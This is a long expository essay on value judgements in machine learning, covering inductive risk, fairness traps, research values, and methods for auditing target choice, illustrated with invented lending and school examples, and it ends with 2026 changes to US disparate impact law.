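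Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so the scientist has to decide when it is strong enough. Rudner argued that this depends on how serious a mistake would be. We would want to be surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Statisticians make the same kind of decision when they pick a significance level, and Rudner quoted a textbook's statement that the usual levels had no rigid theoretical basis. He also wondered how improbable the Manhattan Project's scientists had required an uncontrollable chain reaction to be before the first atomic explosion, and whether they had ever considered the question in those terms.

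The threshold formula, which sets a cut-off according to how bad each of two errors would be, expresses Rudner's argument in numbers. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all. His main example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. Suppose tests show a 99.9% chance that the batch is safe. A doctor might want 99.999% before injecting a child, while a vet might settle for 99% before injecting a pet monkey. If the scientist declares the batch safe, the doctor may rely on a standard that is too low for children. Always applying the strictest standard would avoid this, but the vet would lose a usable vaccine. Jeffrey suggested that the scientist report the probability and let the doctor and the vet each decide.

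Rudner had expected this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 99.9% has still accepted a hypothesis, that 99.9% is the right figure. Jeffrey answered that scientists should no more accept that hypothesis than any other. His answer is reasonable for someone who only holds a degree of belief, but less convincing for someone who has to publish a number for other people to use.

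Jeffrey proposed that scientists could stay neutral by reporting probabilities, but he was more cautious about this than people who cite him often suggest. He admitted that his view required a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines a probability. He also admitted that it looked nothing like ordinary science, since physics textbooks present Maxwell's equations without saying how likely they are to be true. He thought such difficulties might defeat his proposal, but he insisted that they couldn't save Rudner's picture of science.

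### Whether a score avoids the problem

Jeffrey's proposal seems to suit machine learning better than physics, because many models report a probability. In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Johnson considers whether COMPAS could be defended this way. The developer's guide to COMPAS divides case management into five steps (assessment, interpretation, planning, implementation and evaluation) and puts the tool in the first. A judge might use the same score to decide who gets bail or who gets help to stay out of trouble, and these decisions call for different thresholds. On this defence, the judge makes all the value judgements.

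The defence has some merit, since Autor and colleagues' X-ray experiments favoured leaving costs out of training and applying them afterwards. But COMPAS doesn't do what Jeffrey recommended, because its ten-point scale and its cut-off for low risk stay the same whatever the court is deciding.

Human experts have a similar problem when they give advice. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers, partly because of the form in which they must report their results. With risk scores, someone likewise has to decide what to do with a defendant whose estimated risk falls between two points on the scale. Johnson also cites research showing that risk scores influence judges, often in ways that widen disparities in sentencing. She points out that most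 machine learning programs also use the probabilities they estimate to classify people.

A model that reported only a probability, with no label or recommendation, would be a better test of Jeffrey's reply. Douglas argues in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that the risk of error also enters earlier, when scientists choose a method, characterise their data and interpret the results. Her examples come from studies of dioxin, a toxic pollutant. A pathologist who examines a borderline slide from an exposed animal has to record either a tumour or no tumour. Recording too many tumours makes the chemical look more dangerous than it is, which could lead to needless regulation, while recording too few could leave the public exposed. The pathologist makes this decision many times before anyone calculates a probability.

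The lender's data scientists make the same sort of decision. Suppose 1,000 past borrowers closely resemble a new applicant. Of these, 120 went ninety days without paying, and the lender wrote off the debts of 70. The lender has also lost track of 40 others.

| How the lender counts defaults | Applicant's score | Decision if the threshold is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ninety days without a payment | 0.12 | Refuse |
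| Debt written off, and the missing 40 repaid | 0.07 | Approve |
| Debt written off, and the missing 40 defaulted | 0.11 | Refuse |

Someone who agreed with Jeffrey could tell the lender to report all three figures and explain what each one means. That would be an improvement, and it is easy with three figures. But a finished model depends on hundreds of such choices, including how to treat blank fields and when to stop training. Nobody can report the result of every combination, so the data scientists have to decide which uncertainties are worth reporting. That decision depends partly on which mistakes would matter. Johnson raises the possibility that computers could come closer than people do to Jeffrey's ideal of simply calculating what the evidence supports, but somebody would still have to tell the computer what to count as a default.

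Jeffrey's reply therefore works only when a model reports the probability of a clearly defined event, its makers disclose how they handled the data, and the user sets the threshold. In other cases, the argument from inductive risk shows that many technical choices rest on an assumption about which errors are worse. That doesn't by itself make any of them unfair, since a team can weigh the errors carefully and get the balance right.

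### Whether accuracy and simplicity are neutral

Johnson makes the stronger claim that even a superhuman engineer with no prejudices and no employer to please couldn't build a value-free algorithm. Every learner needs an inductive bias, and defenders of neutrality say that engineers can choose it by criteria that concern only the truth. The usual criteria, which come from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, are accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness.

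The philosopher Helen Longino proposed a rival list that includes novelty and a preference for theories that recognise different kinds of things instead of reducing them to one. If accepted theories have overlooked women, a scientist who insists on consistency with those theories will go on overlooking women, even though consistency sounds like a neutral criterion. Johnson concludes from Longino's work that choosing between the lists requires a social value judgement, and that even a criterion such as simplicity takes on the values of the society that applies it.

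Johnson's example is the sleeping pill Ambien, which American regulators approved in 1992. The clinical trials didn't account for average differences in metabolism between men and women, so the recommended dose was the same for both. Twenty years later, researchers found that doctors were prescribing women nearly twice as much as they should have, and that many women still had enough of the drug in their bodies the next morning to impair their driving. Johnson blames a preference for simplicity in a society that treats men as the standard case.

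Sterkenburg thinks parts of this argument are too hasty, because some assumptions that guide learning are simply beliefs about the world. A chemist who sees one sample of a salt form a certain kind of crystal may expect other samples to do the same, because she believes that each crystalline substance has one characteristic form. Her reason is factual, even though she can't prove it from that sample. David Hume's claim that nothing ultimately justifies reasoning from past cases to future ones doesn't help the argument, because if the claim is true, social values can't justify that reasoning either.

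The Ambien case seems to support Sterkenburg on this point. The assumption that one dose suits everyone was false, and researchers corrected it by collecting evidence, without giving up simplicity as a criterion. The value judgement lay in deciding which assumptions were worth checking before millions of patients took the drug.

Sterkenburg himself accepts that value judgements are unavoidable in practice. He discusses a neural network that Yann LeCun and colleagues built in 1989 to read handwritten digits, using zip codes from mail that passed through the Buffalo, New York, post office. An engineer can choose a network suited to images for the factual reason that digits are two-dimensional shapes. But LeCun's team noticed that the network made mistakes on handwriting styles missing from the training data. Whether Buffalo's handwriting is representative enough depends on the consequences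 for people whose writing the network misreads, which are more serious when the delayed mail is a benefit cheque than when it is a birthday card.

### Looking beyond the code

The arguments so far concern values in the engineer's decisions. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) starts from the setting in which people use the finished product. Programmers like to treat software as a self-contained unit with inputs and outputs, which is useful when building it. The paper argues that fairness belongs to the whole system of people, rules and machines, so anyone who looks for it in the software alone will fall into one of five traps. The examples in the table are invented.

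| Trap | Mistake | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Modelling only part of the system that has to be fair | A team tests a bail score but not what judges do with it |
| Portability | Moving a tool to a setting it wasn't made for | A rural clinic adopts a model built for a city hospital with its own intensive care unit |
| Formalism | Treating a formula as the whole meaning of fairness | An employer equalises rejection rates but gives nobody a reason or an appeal |
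| Ripple effect | Overlooking how people change once the tool arrives | Judges who receive a score for danger pay less attention to rehabilitation |
| Solutionism | Assuming that the best answer is a technical one | A council builds a model to find mistaken benefit claims when a clearer form would prevent most of them |

Cooper (2020), in *Where Is the Normative Proof?*, gives a good example of the framing trap. Dutta and colleagues had shown mathematically that collecting more data about only the disadvantaged group could make a model fairer without reducing its accuracy for anyone else. Cooper doesn't dispute the proof, but objects that the proposal treats data collection as harmless, although American authorities have a long history of watching minorities more closely than other people. Cooper thinks the extra collection would almost certainly be unfair for mortgages but might be tolerable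 in healthcare. The case is good evidence that a technical result can assume a value, because the recommendation follows from the mathematics only if one also judges the fairer model to be worth the extra surveillance.

The traps mostly show that the same code can have very different effects in different places. Stinson once supervised an exam at a large North American university where students were seated alphabetically. About 80 of them had surnames beginning with Z, and all but one were Asian. The seating did them no harm, since their hall had the same lighting and desks as the others. But when Toronto's school boards assigned teachers in alphabetical order, children whose surnames began with Z lost two weeks of school.

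This is a good answer to the common objection that algorithms are only mathematics. Stinson agrees that a bare rule of arithmetic or logic can't be biased, but uses "algorithm" to mean a set of rules for a particular task, and such rules can be unfair. This leaves alphabetical order itself neutral, which is a partial concession to the objection.

Batya Friedman and colleagues began developing value sensitive design in the 1990s to try to turn such criticism into a way of working. Designers who use it identify everyone a system affects and the values at stake for them, ask those people for their views, and study how particular technical features help or hinder each value. They are supposed to move back and forth between these tasks throughout a project. They also have to consider indirect stakeholders, who are affected by the system but never use it. The lender, for example, would have to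 talk to rejected applicants as well as its loan officers. In one of Friedman's projects, large screens gave office workers a live view of a public plaza, and the researchers also asked people who walked across the plaza how they felt about appearing on screen.

Critics complain that value sensitive design has no rule for resolving the conflicts it reveals, such as one between office workers who enjoy the view and passers-by who resent it. Noëmi Manders-Huits argued in 2011 that the method needs an accompanying ethical theory, because finding out what people value doesn't show what would be right. This is a fair criticism, though few design methods could meet it. A designer who knows that passers-by object is still better placed than one who never asked. The lack of a rule matters most when a company runs the process, because it can consult everybody and then give its own interests the most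 weight.

### What researchers say they value

The people who invent machine learning methods also decide what counts as an improvement. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) argues that researchers organise their work around types of model, such as deep learning, and that social and political values help determine when they move from one type to another.

Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, looked for such values in the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, ICML and NeurIPS, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Six researchers from several disciplines read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, and labelled more than 3,500 sentences with the qualities that each presented as desirable. They started with a list of ethical principles and users' rights from earlier literature and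 added other values as they found them, ending with 59.

| Finding | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Values performance | 96% |
| Values generalisation to new data or tasks | 89% |
| Values efficiency | 84% |
| Values novelty | 77% |
| Mentions no need of society at large | 68% |
| Rigorously connects the work to such a need | 4% |
| Mentions no possible harm | 98% |

The researchers looked for autonomy, justice and respect for persons, but none of the papers mentioned any of them. The share of papers with at least one author from a company rose from 24% in the earlier pair of years to 55% in the later pair.

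Birhane and colleagues conclude that the field's main values, as researchers currently define them, tend to concentrate power. Their close reading of the papers supports this better than their counts of which values the papers mention. Researchers who praise a technical property may still care who benefits from it, and a short paper on a faster algorithm may not be the place to discuss justice. The close reading found that papers consistently took performance to mean accuracy averaged over individual cases, with equal weight for each, and never discussed the alternatives. Papers usually praised efficiency because it allowed bigger models, and none gave evidence that it would help people with few resources. These are assumptions about what matters, and researchers could have made different ones.

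The study has other limits. Pairs of readers agreed only moderately about which values a paper expressed (a kappa of 0.45), although they agreed more closely about whether it mentioned harms or social needs. The researchers chose highly cited papers for their influence, and such papers aren't typical. The sample also ends in 2019, the year before NeurIPS began asking authors to discuss the broader impact of their work, so the 98% figure may well be out of date.

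Jiang, August and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, extended the idea to 226,600 abstracts published between 2013 and 2022. They labelled 1,032 sentences by hand and used them to develop word lists for detecting ten values automatically. Abstracts in areas of AI such as computer vision again stressed performance, generalisation and novelty, while those in computer architecture stressed efficiency and performance. This supports the finding about which values researchers advertise, and the differences between fields suggest that the values aren't inevitable in computing. The study is a poor test of the silence about harms, because authors seldom discuss harms in an abstract. Birhane and colleagues had also tried automatic labelling and found that it missed subtly expressed values.

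Researchers can discuss these choices openly when they want to. In *Foundational values for foundation models*, Baxter and Germani (2026) examined work on medical imaging and found detailed justifications both for using foundation models (large general-purpose models that others adapt) and for avoiding them.

### The case for neutrality

An engineer might accept all this and still say that the client should decide on values. A tax agency answers to elected politicians, so an unelected programmer who quietly builds a personal view of justice into the audit model takes a decision away from the people accountable for it. Jeffrey's scientist similarly leaves the decisions to the doctor and the vet. Rehak (2025) argues in *AI Narrative Breakdown* that AI systems get their purposes from outside, and that responsibility for them lies with the organisations that build or buy them.

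This is persuasive as a view about who should decide, but it doesn't show that engineering is neutral. Clients rarely specify enough. The lender's executives asked for profit and said nothing about late payers, so whoever defined default made that decision for them. Engineers who want to leave values to the client have to notice such choices and ask about them, which they won't do if they believe the choices are purely technical. A client can also want something wrong, and an engineer who knowingly helps shares the blame.

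Some technical choices make no moral difference. If two programs always sort a list into the same order, at the same speed and cost, no borrower has reason to care which one the lender uses. Critics can answer that the programmer is working on a project that somebody chose for reasons involving values. Ward regards such claims as true but uninteresting, because they apply to everything in science. Johnson also sets aside algorithms that exist only as academic exercises. The claim that every technical choice carries a value judgement is therefore false if it means that each choice is itself made for reasons involving values, and trivial if it means only that each choice is part of a project chosen for such reasons.

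But engineers can't always tell which choices are harmless. A random seed can determine who gets a loan, and the size of a tokeniser's vocabulary can determine how much Amharic speakers pay to use a language model, though both look like routine technical settings. It makes sense to ask engineers to justify a choice only when it changes what people receive.

The last objection is that if every choice is biased, calling something biased no longer identifies a wrong. Using the word this loosely also helps the worst offenders. A lender caught turning away reliable borrowers from one ethnic group could reply that all models are biased. Like Danks and London, Maghool and Ceravolo (2026, *The Gold in Bias*) treat bias as relative to a goal or reference, so what looks like bias in one setting may be intended in another.

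The objection applies to careless critics, but not to anyone who distinguishes the three claims and reserves "unfair bias" for systematic discrimination on unreasonable grounds. Comparing the lender's decisions under both definitions of default would show that the ninety-day rule causes fruit pickers to lose loans. Rudner's argument would show that the rule depends on a judgement about how bad late payment is. To call the rule unfair, the fruit pickers would need a further reason, such as that the lender's records already show them catching up on payments every spring.

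## Methods for auditing design choices

To challenge the ninety-day rule, the fruit pickers would need someone to examine how the lender defined default. Most auditors instead examine the system's decisions. They compare how often it selects people from different groups, or how often it makes mistakes about them, and report any gap. Outsiders can sometimes do these audits without the company's help, but a system with the wrong target can still pass them.

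Suppose a secondary school with 1,000 pupils can give 100 of them a mentor and wants to choose those most likely to drop out. It has complete attendance records but patchy dropout records, so it buys software that predicts how many days each pupil will miss next year. Two hundred of the pupils recently arrived from abroad. They miss no more school than the others, but some are still learning the language of the lessons and fall behind without missing a day. The school tries the software for a year before assigning any mentors.

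| Pupils, ranked by predicted absence | Days missed, settled pupils | Days missed, newcomers | Settled pupils who left | Newcomers who left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 100 | 30 | 30 | 24 of 80 (30%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Next 200 | 15 | 15 | 16 of 160 (10%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Other 700 | 4 | 4 | 14 of 560 (2.5%) | 21 of 140 (15%) |

The software predicts absences equally well for both groups and would give a mentor to 10% of each, so an auditor who checked only its predictions and selections would approve it. But newcomers were two to six times as likely to leave as settled pupils in the same band. Even newcomers in the bottom band left more often than settled pupils in the middle band.

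### The label-choice audit

In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) describe a four-step audit for finding this fault. It draws on their work with dozens of health organisations, including the study of the hospital algorithm that predicted cost. They call a system biased if people with the same score have different needs depending on their race or another sensitive trait. They argue that no automated check can reveal a wrong target, because a person first has to state what the system ought to predict.

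The audit starts with an inventory of every algorithm the organisation uses. Obermeyer and colleagues count any number given to a decision-maker to inform a decision as an algorithm, so the school would list simple points rules as well as its new software. Staff may not realise that they use an algorithm, so the playbook suggests searching databases for words such as "score" and "risk". A senior manager, called the steward, keeps the list up to date.

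The auditors then screen each algorithm by writing down its ideal target, its actual target and how likely the difference between them is to cause bias.

| Algorithm | Ideal target | Actual target | Risk of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking for mentors | Leaving school early when a mentor could have prevented it | Days missed next year | High, because newcomers can struggle without missing school |

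Obermeyer and colleagues give a similar example from clinics that predict which patients will miss appointments. The clinics want to know who will choose not to come, but their records also include people who couldn't get there.

For each of the algorithms that worry them most, the auditors then draw a chart with the algorithm's score on the horizontal axis, the average of the ideal target on the vertical axis, and a separate line for each group. If the lines diverge, equal scores don't mean equal need. The two right-hand columns of the school's table contain the data for such a chart. A small school would need several years of records, though, because with only 20 newcomers in the top band, their true rate of leaving could plausibly be between 39% and 78%.

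No single record measures need perfectly, so the auditors should repeat the comparison with other measures, such as failed courses. They should also decide which mistakes matter most. At one hospital, Obermeyer and colleagues studied the rules for deciding which emergency patients a doctor should see first. They concentrated on the critical cases that the rules missed, because a quick look at a patient who turns out to be fine does little harm. Doctors and nurses listed the conditions they would least want to miss, and the researchers found that the rules identified these more reliably in white patients than in black patients.

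In the third step, the organisation retrains the model on a label closer to the ideal target and changes nothing else. The school could use old registers to work out which pupils left, then train a model on that. Suppose the new model's top 100 contains 50 settled pupils, 25 of whom left, and 50 newcomers, 30 of whom left. The school would then reach 55 of the 99 pupils who left that year, compared with 36 under the old ranking. But it would select 6% of settled pupils and 25% of newcomers, so an auditor who insisted on equal selection rates would reject the new model, even though it is better, and approve the old one.

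If there is no suitable label, the organisation may be able to collect one. One of the playbook's partner organisations wanted to find diabetic patients with high blood sugar, but people who rarely saw a doctor had no test results, and a model trained on everyone would have treated them as healthy. The partner trained its model only on patients with results, used it to score the rest, and planned to send home testing kits to those at highest risk. If nothing works, Obermeyer and colleagues recommend that the organisation stop using the algorithm.

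The last step is prevention. The organisation records the ideal and actual targets of each new algorithm, gives staff a safe way to report concerns, schedules further audits and makes a permanent team responsible for them.

The audit depends on an accurate measure of the ideal target. If newcomers' families often move to another town without telling the school, some of the pupils the school counts as having left may be in class elsewhere, and the chart will exaggerate the gap. A school that bought its software may also be unable to retrain it. The most serious limit is that the auditors derive the ideal target from the decision the algorithm supports, without questioning that decision. If the school wanted the list so it could push weak pupils out before their exams lowered its results, the same four steps would help it identify those pupils more accurately.

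### Reviews before and during development

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart et al., 2020) proposes a five-stage internal audit that starts while a company is still developing a product. The audit draws on practices from industries such as aerospace and medical devices, where engineers record their design decisions and list in advance the ways a part could fail.

| Stage | What the internal auditors do | At the company that makes the school's software |
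|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Review the intended use and its likely effects on people | Discuss whether ranking pupils is a good way to keep them in school |
| Mapping | Identify the people involved and interview the staff | Find out who chose absences as the target, and why |
| Artifact collection | Gather the documents that describe the data and the model | Notice that none of them mentions pupils who left |
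| Testing | Look for failures and rate how likely and how serious they are | Try the model on pupils who attend every day and fail |
| Reflection | Compare the findings with the company's principles and agree on repairs | Change the target, or cancel the product |

The scoping stage gives someone a formal chance to question a system's purpose before the company has spent much money on it. Internal auditors can also see code, data and emails that outsiders can't. But they work for the company, and managers can ignore their findings or keep them secret. Raji and colleagues explain the framework with imaginary products, so their paper doesn't show how managers respond to real findings.

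A validity review takes fewer resources and needs no data. Before anyone trains a model, the team writes down the construct it cares about and the label it proposes to use, then works through questions like those in Jacobs and Wallach's validity tests. One question is whether the label captures the whole construct. At the school, the team would look for pupils who might leave without first missing many days, and a language teacher could probably name several immediately. The team then keeps the label, changes it or drops the project. The review can't show how large a problem is, and it depends on the language teacher taking part.

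In *ECHO*, Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali offer a more systematic way to involve other people. For a field such as hiring, they list the people who would be involved or affected. They write short scenarios, each showing one kind of bias, and have volunteers and a language model mark which harms each scenario could plausibly cause. They put the answers in a table with biases on one axis, people on the other and harms in the cells. In trials on hiring and medical diagnosis, the harms that people linked to a given bias depended on the setting.

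The school could use this method before buying anything. One scenario might describe a girl who never misses a day of school, can't follow her chemistry lessons and gets no mentor. But the method collects opinions about what might happen rather than evidence that it does. The five kinds of bias it covers arise from choices about data, models, evaluation and use, so a participant who thinks nobody should rank pupils at all has no obvious place to record that objection.

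### Showing people the effect of a different target

A team that has discussed several possible targets may still not know how much the choice matters. *Fairness-Aware Interactive Target Variable Definition* (Gala, Phillips-Brown and colleagues, 2025) presents FairTargetSim, a tool for showing this, with hiring as the example. Some employers have current employees they consider good play cognitive test games, then train a model to find applicants with similar results, so the target is based on their idea of a good employee.

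FairTargetSim lets users compare two definitions of a good employee. They move sliders to set how much memory, processing speed, reasoning, attention and self-restraint matter, then repeat this with different weights. The software applies each set of weights to real people's results on eleven tests. For each set, it labels 100 people drawn at random from the top 15% as good employees, then trains a model on those labels. Charts compare the two models by whom they select, their accuracy, and how their error rates differ by sex, age, education and nationality. Gala and colleagues report that different definitions often lead to major differences in who gets selected.

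The tool could help an engineer explain to a manager why the definition matters. It can't show which definition is better, because the data contain no measure of how well anybody did a job. The random draw could also make two models differ somewhat even if the user set the sliders identically.

Gala and colleagues list user studies and real hiring as future work, so there is no evidence yet that people who use the tool choose better targets. The closest evidence is Guo and colleagues' experiment, in which students who saw relevance scores chose more relevant targets than students who didn't. That experiment tested a different tool, but it suggests that what a screen shows can change what people choose.

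### Running every defensible version

FairTargetSim compares two versions of a model, while multiverse analysis compares thousands. Psychologists developed multiverse analysis because researchers can often reach different conclusions from the same data by making slightly different but reasonable choices. The analyst lists the choices and the defensible options for each, runs every combination and reports all the results.

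Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, adapted this to fairness. They used American census data on people under 65 with incomes below $30,000, and trained models to predict who had public health insurance. They varied nine choices, including which groups to leave out of the training data, whether to sort ages into bands, what type of model to use and where to set the threshold. With two to five options each, these gave 61,440 combinations. They scored each model by the equalised odds difference,

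score = max(largest gap in true positive rates, largest gap in false positive rates),

where the true positive rate is the share of insured people whom the model correctly identifies, and the gaps are between any two racial groups. A score of 0 means equal error rates and 1 is the worst possible.

| Result | Figure |
|---|---|
| Range of fairness scores across all models | 0 to 1 |
| Range of accuracy | 41.9% to 72.2% |
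| Correlation between accuracy and the fairness score | 0.19 |
| Ways of evaluating each finished model | 28 |
| Models whose score moved by at least 0.9 when only the evaluation changed | 94.5% |
| Models whose score moved all the way from 0 to 1 | 5.8% |

In a statistical breakdown, Simson and colleagues attributed 37.5% of the variation in fairness scores to how they divided the data between training and testing, which few teams would think of as a fairness decision. They attributed another 31.3% to the combination of that choice with the threshold. The scores also depended heavily on how the model was evaluated. One fairly typical model scored 0.64 when they tested it on everyone and compared every racial group, but they could bring its score down to a perfect 0 by testing it on a different part of the population or merging the minority groups. They call manipulating the evaluation this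 way "fairness hacking" and want developers to publish the full range of scores so that nobody can report only the best result.

Some of the spread probably reflects very small groups. The smallest racial group made up about 0.01% of the data, and if only one of its members in the test set has insurance, the group's true positive rate is either 0 or 100%. The score is the largest gap between any two groups, so the prediction for one person can determine it. This might also help explain why it mattered so much how the data was split. Not every option was defensible. Simson and colleagues strongly advise against excluding minority groups, but included that option because published studies do it.

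The amount of computation is manageable. When the researchers analysed a random 1% of the combinations, they identified the same important choices almost perfectly, although they ranked the minor ones much less reliably. They studied only one task, so they don't claim that the same choices would matter elsewhere.

All 61,440 models also predict the same thing, so the analysis can't reveal a bad target. An analyst could vary the target too. The school could combine three labels (absences, failed courses and leaving) with two ways of counting pupils who transfer, three thresholds and two test populations, giving 36 combinations. But it would have to compare them all against the same measure of need, and choosing that measure again requires deciding what the school is trying to achieve.

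### Searching for a less discriminatory algorithm

Disparate impact law gives American lawyers another reason to compare models. The plaintiff first shows that a neutral policy affects one group worse, such as a lending policy that approves fewer women. The firm can answer that the policy serves a legitimate business need. The plaintiff can still win by identifying an alternative that would meet that need equally well with a smaller disparity. When the policy is a model, researchers call this alternative a less discriminatory algorithm.

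*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that an algorithm with a disparate impact has a less discriminatory alternative in nearly all cases. The argument relies on model multiplicity, the fact that different models can perform the same task equally well. Because few people outside a firm can look for such an alternative, the paper argues that firms should have to make a reasonable search.

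*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) examines what a search for such an algorithm can achieve and identifies a problem with how a court would judge the result. Suppose someone sues a lender. The lender has records of past borrowers, and the court can also see everyone who has applied since. An opponent could propose a rule that approves exactly those past borrowers who repaid and all of the later applicants. The rule is perfectly accurate on the first group and has no disparity on the second, but it is useless for the next applicant. Developers normally catch such rules by testing them on data the model hasn't seen, but by the time of a trial there may be none left. Laufer and colleagues conclude that no measurement on existing data can settle the matter. A court has to judge whether the alternative could reasonably be expected to do as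 well on future applicants, for instance by being suspicious of one that is far more complicated than the original.

They also tested two defences a firm might raise. One is that a smaller disparity always costs accuracy. Let the firm's utility be its true positive rate minus λ times its false positive rate, where "positive" now means a good payer and λ says how much the firm minds approving a bad one. A decision rule with equal selection rates and at least the same utility exists whenever the firm's current utility is no higher than

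U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (b₁ − b₂).

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups with the higher and lower repayment rates, b₁ and b₂ are those rates, and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of people who repaid and defaulted. In the lender's two groups of 50, 43 and 37 people repaid. If λ is 1, then

U* = 1 − min(50/80, 50/20) × (0.86 − 0.74) = 0.925.

A perfect model would approve 43 people in one group and 37 in the other. Equalising approvals with the least loss of utility means refusing six good payers in the first group, which lowers the true positive rate from 100% to 92.5%. The lender's actual model approves 70 of the 80 good payers and 5 of the 20 defaulters, so its utility (true positive rate minus false positive rate) is 0.875 − 0.25, or 0.625. That is too far from perfect for the lender to claim that it is mathematically necessary to trade accuracy for equality.

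This rebuts the firm's defence but doesn't supply a better model. The calculation assumes somebody already knows who will repay, and Laufer and colleagues caution that a real model may not be able to reach every point the formula allows.

The other defence is that the search would take too long. Nobody knows a fast general method for finding the very least discriminatory algorithm, but Laufer and colleagues prove that a firm with full information about the population can efficiently find one as close to the best as it likes. If the law ignores tiny improvements, the difficulty of finding the perfect answer is a weak excuse.

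They then tried a simple search on real data. They trained many versions of a model, picked the one out of 100 with the smallest gap in selection rates, and tested it on people whose data they had not used for training or selection. The table shows the average results for predicting which Americans earn more than $50,000.

| Type of model | What varied between versions | Change in the selection gap | Change in utility | How often the chosen model really had the smallest gap |
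|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Training sample | −4.5 points | −0.011 (not significant) | 73% |
| Logistic regression | Training sample | −1.7 points | −0.019 | 64% |
| Random forest | Training sample | −1.0 points | +0.012 | 37% |
| Random forest | Random seed | −0.6 points | +0.013 | 30% |

For the random forest, the search narrowed the gap slightly without a tradeoff. On a smaller set of German credit records, where the gap was already tiny, the search made no significant difference, and it picked the truly best of the 100 models less than 2% of the time, hardly better than chance. These results don't support the claim that multiplicity will nearly always provide a worthwhile alternative, although Laufer and colleagues tested only very simple searches. The last column matters in court because it shows that a firm acting in good faith will often reject a model that later proves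 less discriminatory.

*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule for when a firm can stop training models in search of a smaller gap between groups. If training another model costs c and the firm values each unit of reduction in the gap at b, it may stop once the expected reduction from one more model falls below c/b. The firm uses the models it has already trained to calculate an upper limit on that reduction, and can show this limit to a court. On public credit and housing data, the gain per additional model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and sometimes after fewer than ten.

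When a lender can stop searching depends heavily on b, the dollar value it places on narrowing the gap by one percentage point. Suppose training a model costs $200. A lender that sets b at $10,000 can stop when the next model would narrow the gap by less than 0.02 points. One that sets b at $1,000 can stop at 0.2 points, perhaps almost immediately. The statistics are equally sound in both cases, so a regulator who reads the certificate should first check who chose b.

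Laufer and colleagues keep the target and the training data fixed, though they note that a plaintiff could challenge both. At the school, the absence model already selects 10% of each group, so their search would have no gap to reduce. A legal challenge can go further than this search. Obermeyer and colleagues cite *Dothard v. Rawlinson*, a 1977 case in which the Supreme Court ruled against a prison system that required guards to meet a minimum height and weight. The prisons wanted strong guards but used size as a proxy and never tested strength.

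### Where American disparate impact law stands

Federal agencies have spent the past year abandoning this part of the law. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reported that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau would stop using disparate impact to enforce the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

The regulator, the CFPB, put the rule into effect on July 21, 2026. Two civil rights and community groups challenged it in a Massachusetts federal court on October 29, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), which was written for an organisation that represents them. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that it was the second such suit.

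| Area | What has changed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | The CFPB's rule took effect in July 2026, and opponents are challenging it in court | CFPB |
| Housing | The housing department proposed in January 2026 to remove its regulations | HUD |
| Employment | The Justice Department issued an opinion in June 2026 that employers are liable only where a practice suggests probable intent | Courthouse News |
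| Programs with federal funding | The Justice Department removed its disparate impact provisions in December 2025 | National Apartment Association |

Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate impact claims. The National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* describes the change for federally funded programs.

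Nixon Peabody's *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026) advises landlords that courts still recognise disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act, whatever happens to the regulations. The act also covers loans for buying homes, so a mortgage lender still has a federal reason to search for a less discriminatory model. The invented lender makes only personal loans and has a much weaker federal reason to search, unless the challenges to the CFPB's rule succeed.

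The employment opinion bears most directly on targets. Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, reports that the opinion would have courts presume that selection procedures such as aptitude tests relate to the job, and would leave employers liable only for irrational or arbitrary ones. The opinion guides the executive branch but doesn't bind judges. The employment commission has since sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its own guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Burrows (2026), a former chair of that commission, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the law's basic question about any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. Under the Justice Department's presumption, employers would rarely have to show that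 it does.

### Audits that the law requires

New York City took a different approach with Local Law 144, which it began to enforce in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants or employees in the city must have an independent auditor test it every year, and must publish a summary. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two:

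impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group.

If the tool gives scores instead of decisions, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

If the city applied this ratio to the invented school, the absence model would get a perfect 1. The retrained model, which finds far more of the pupils who leave, would get 0.25 for settled pupils. The ratio doesn't measure whether the tool assesses something relevant to the job, or how often it wrongly rejects good applicants. The law doesn't require ratios for age or disability. It also sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and keep using the tool.

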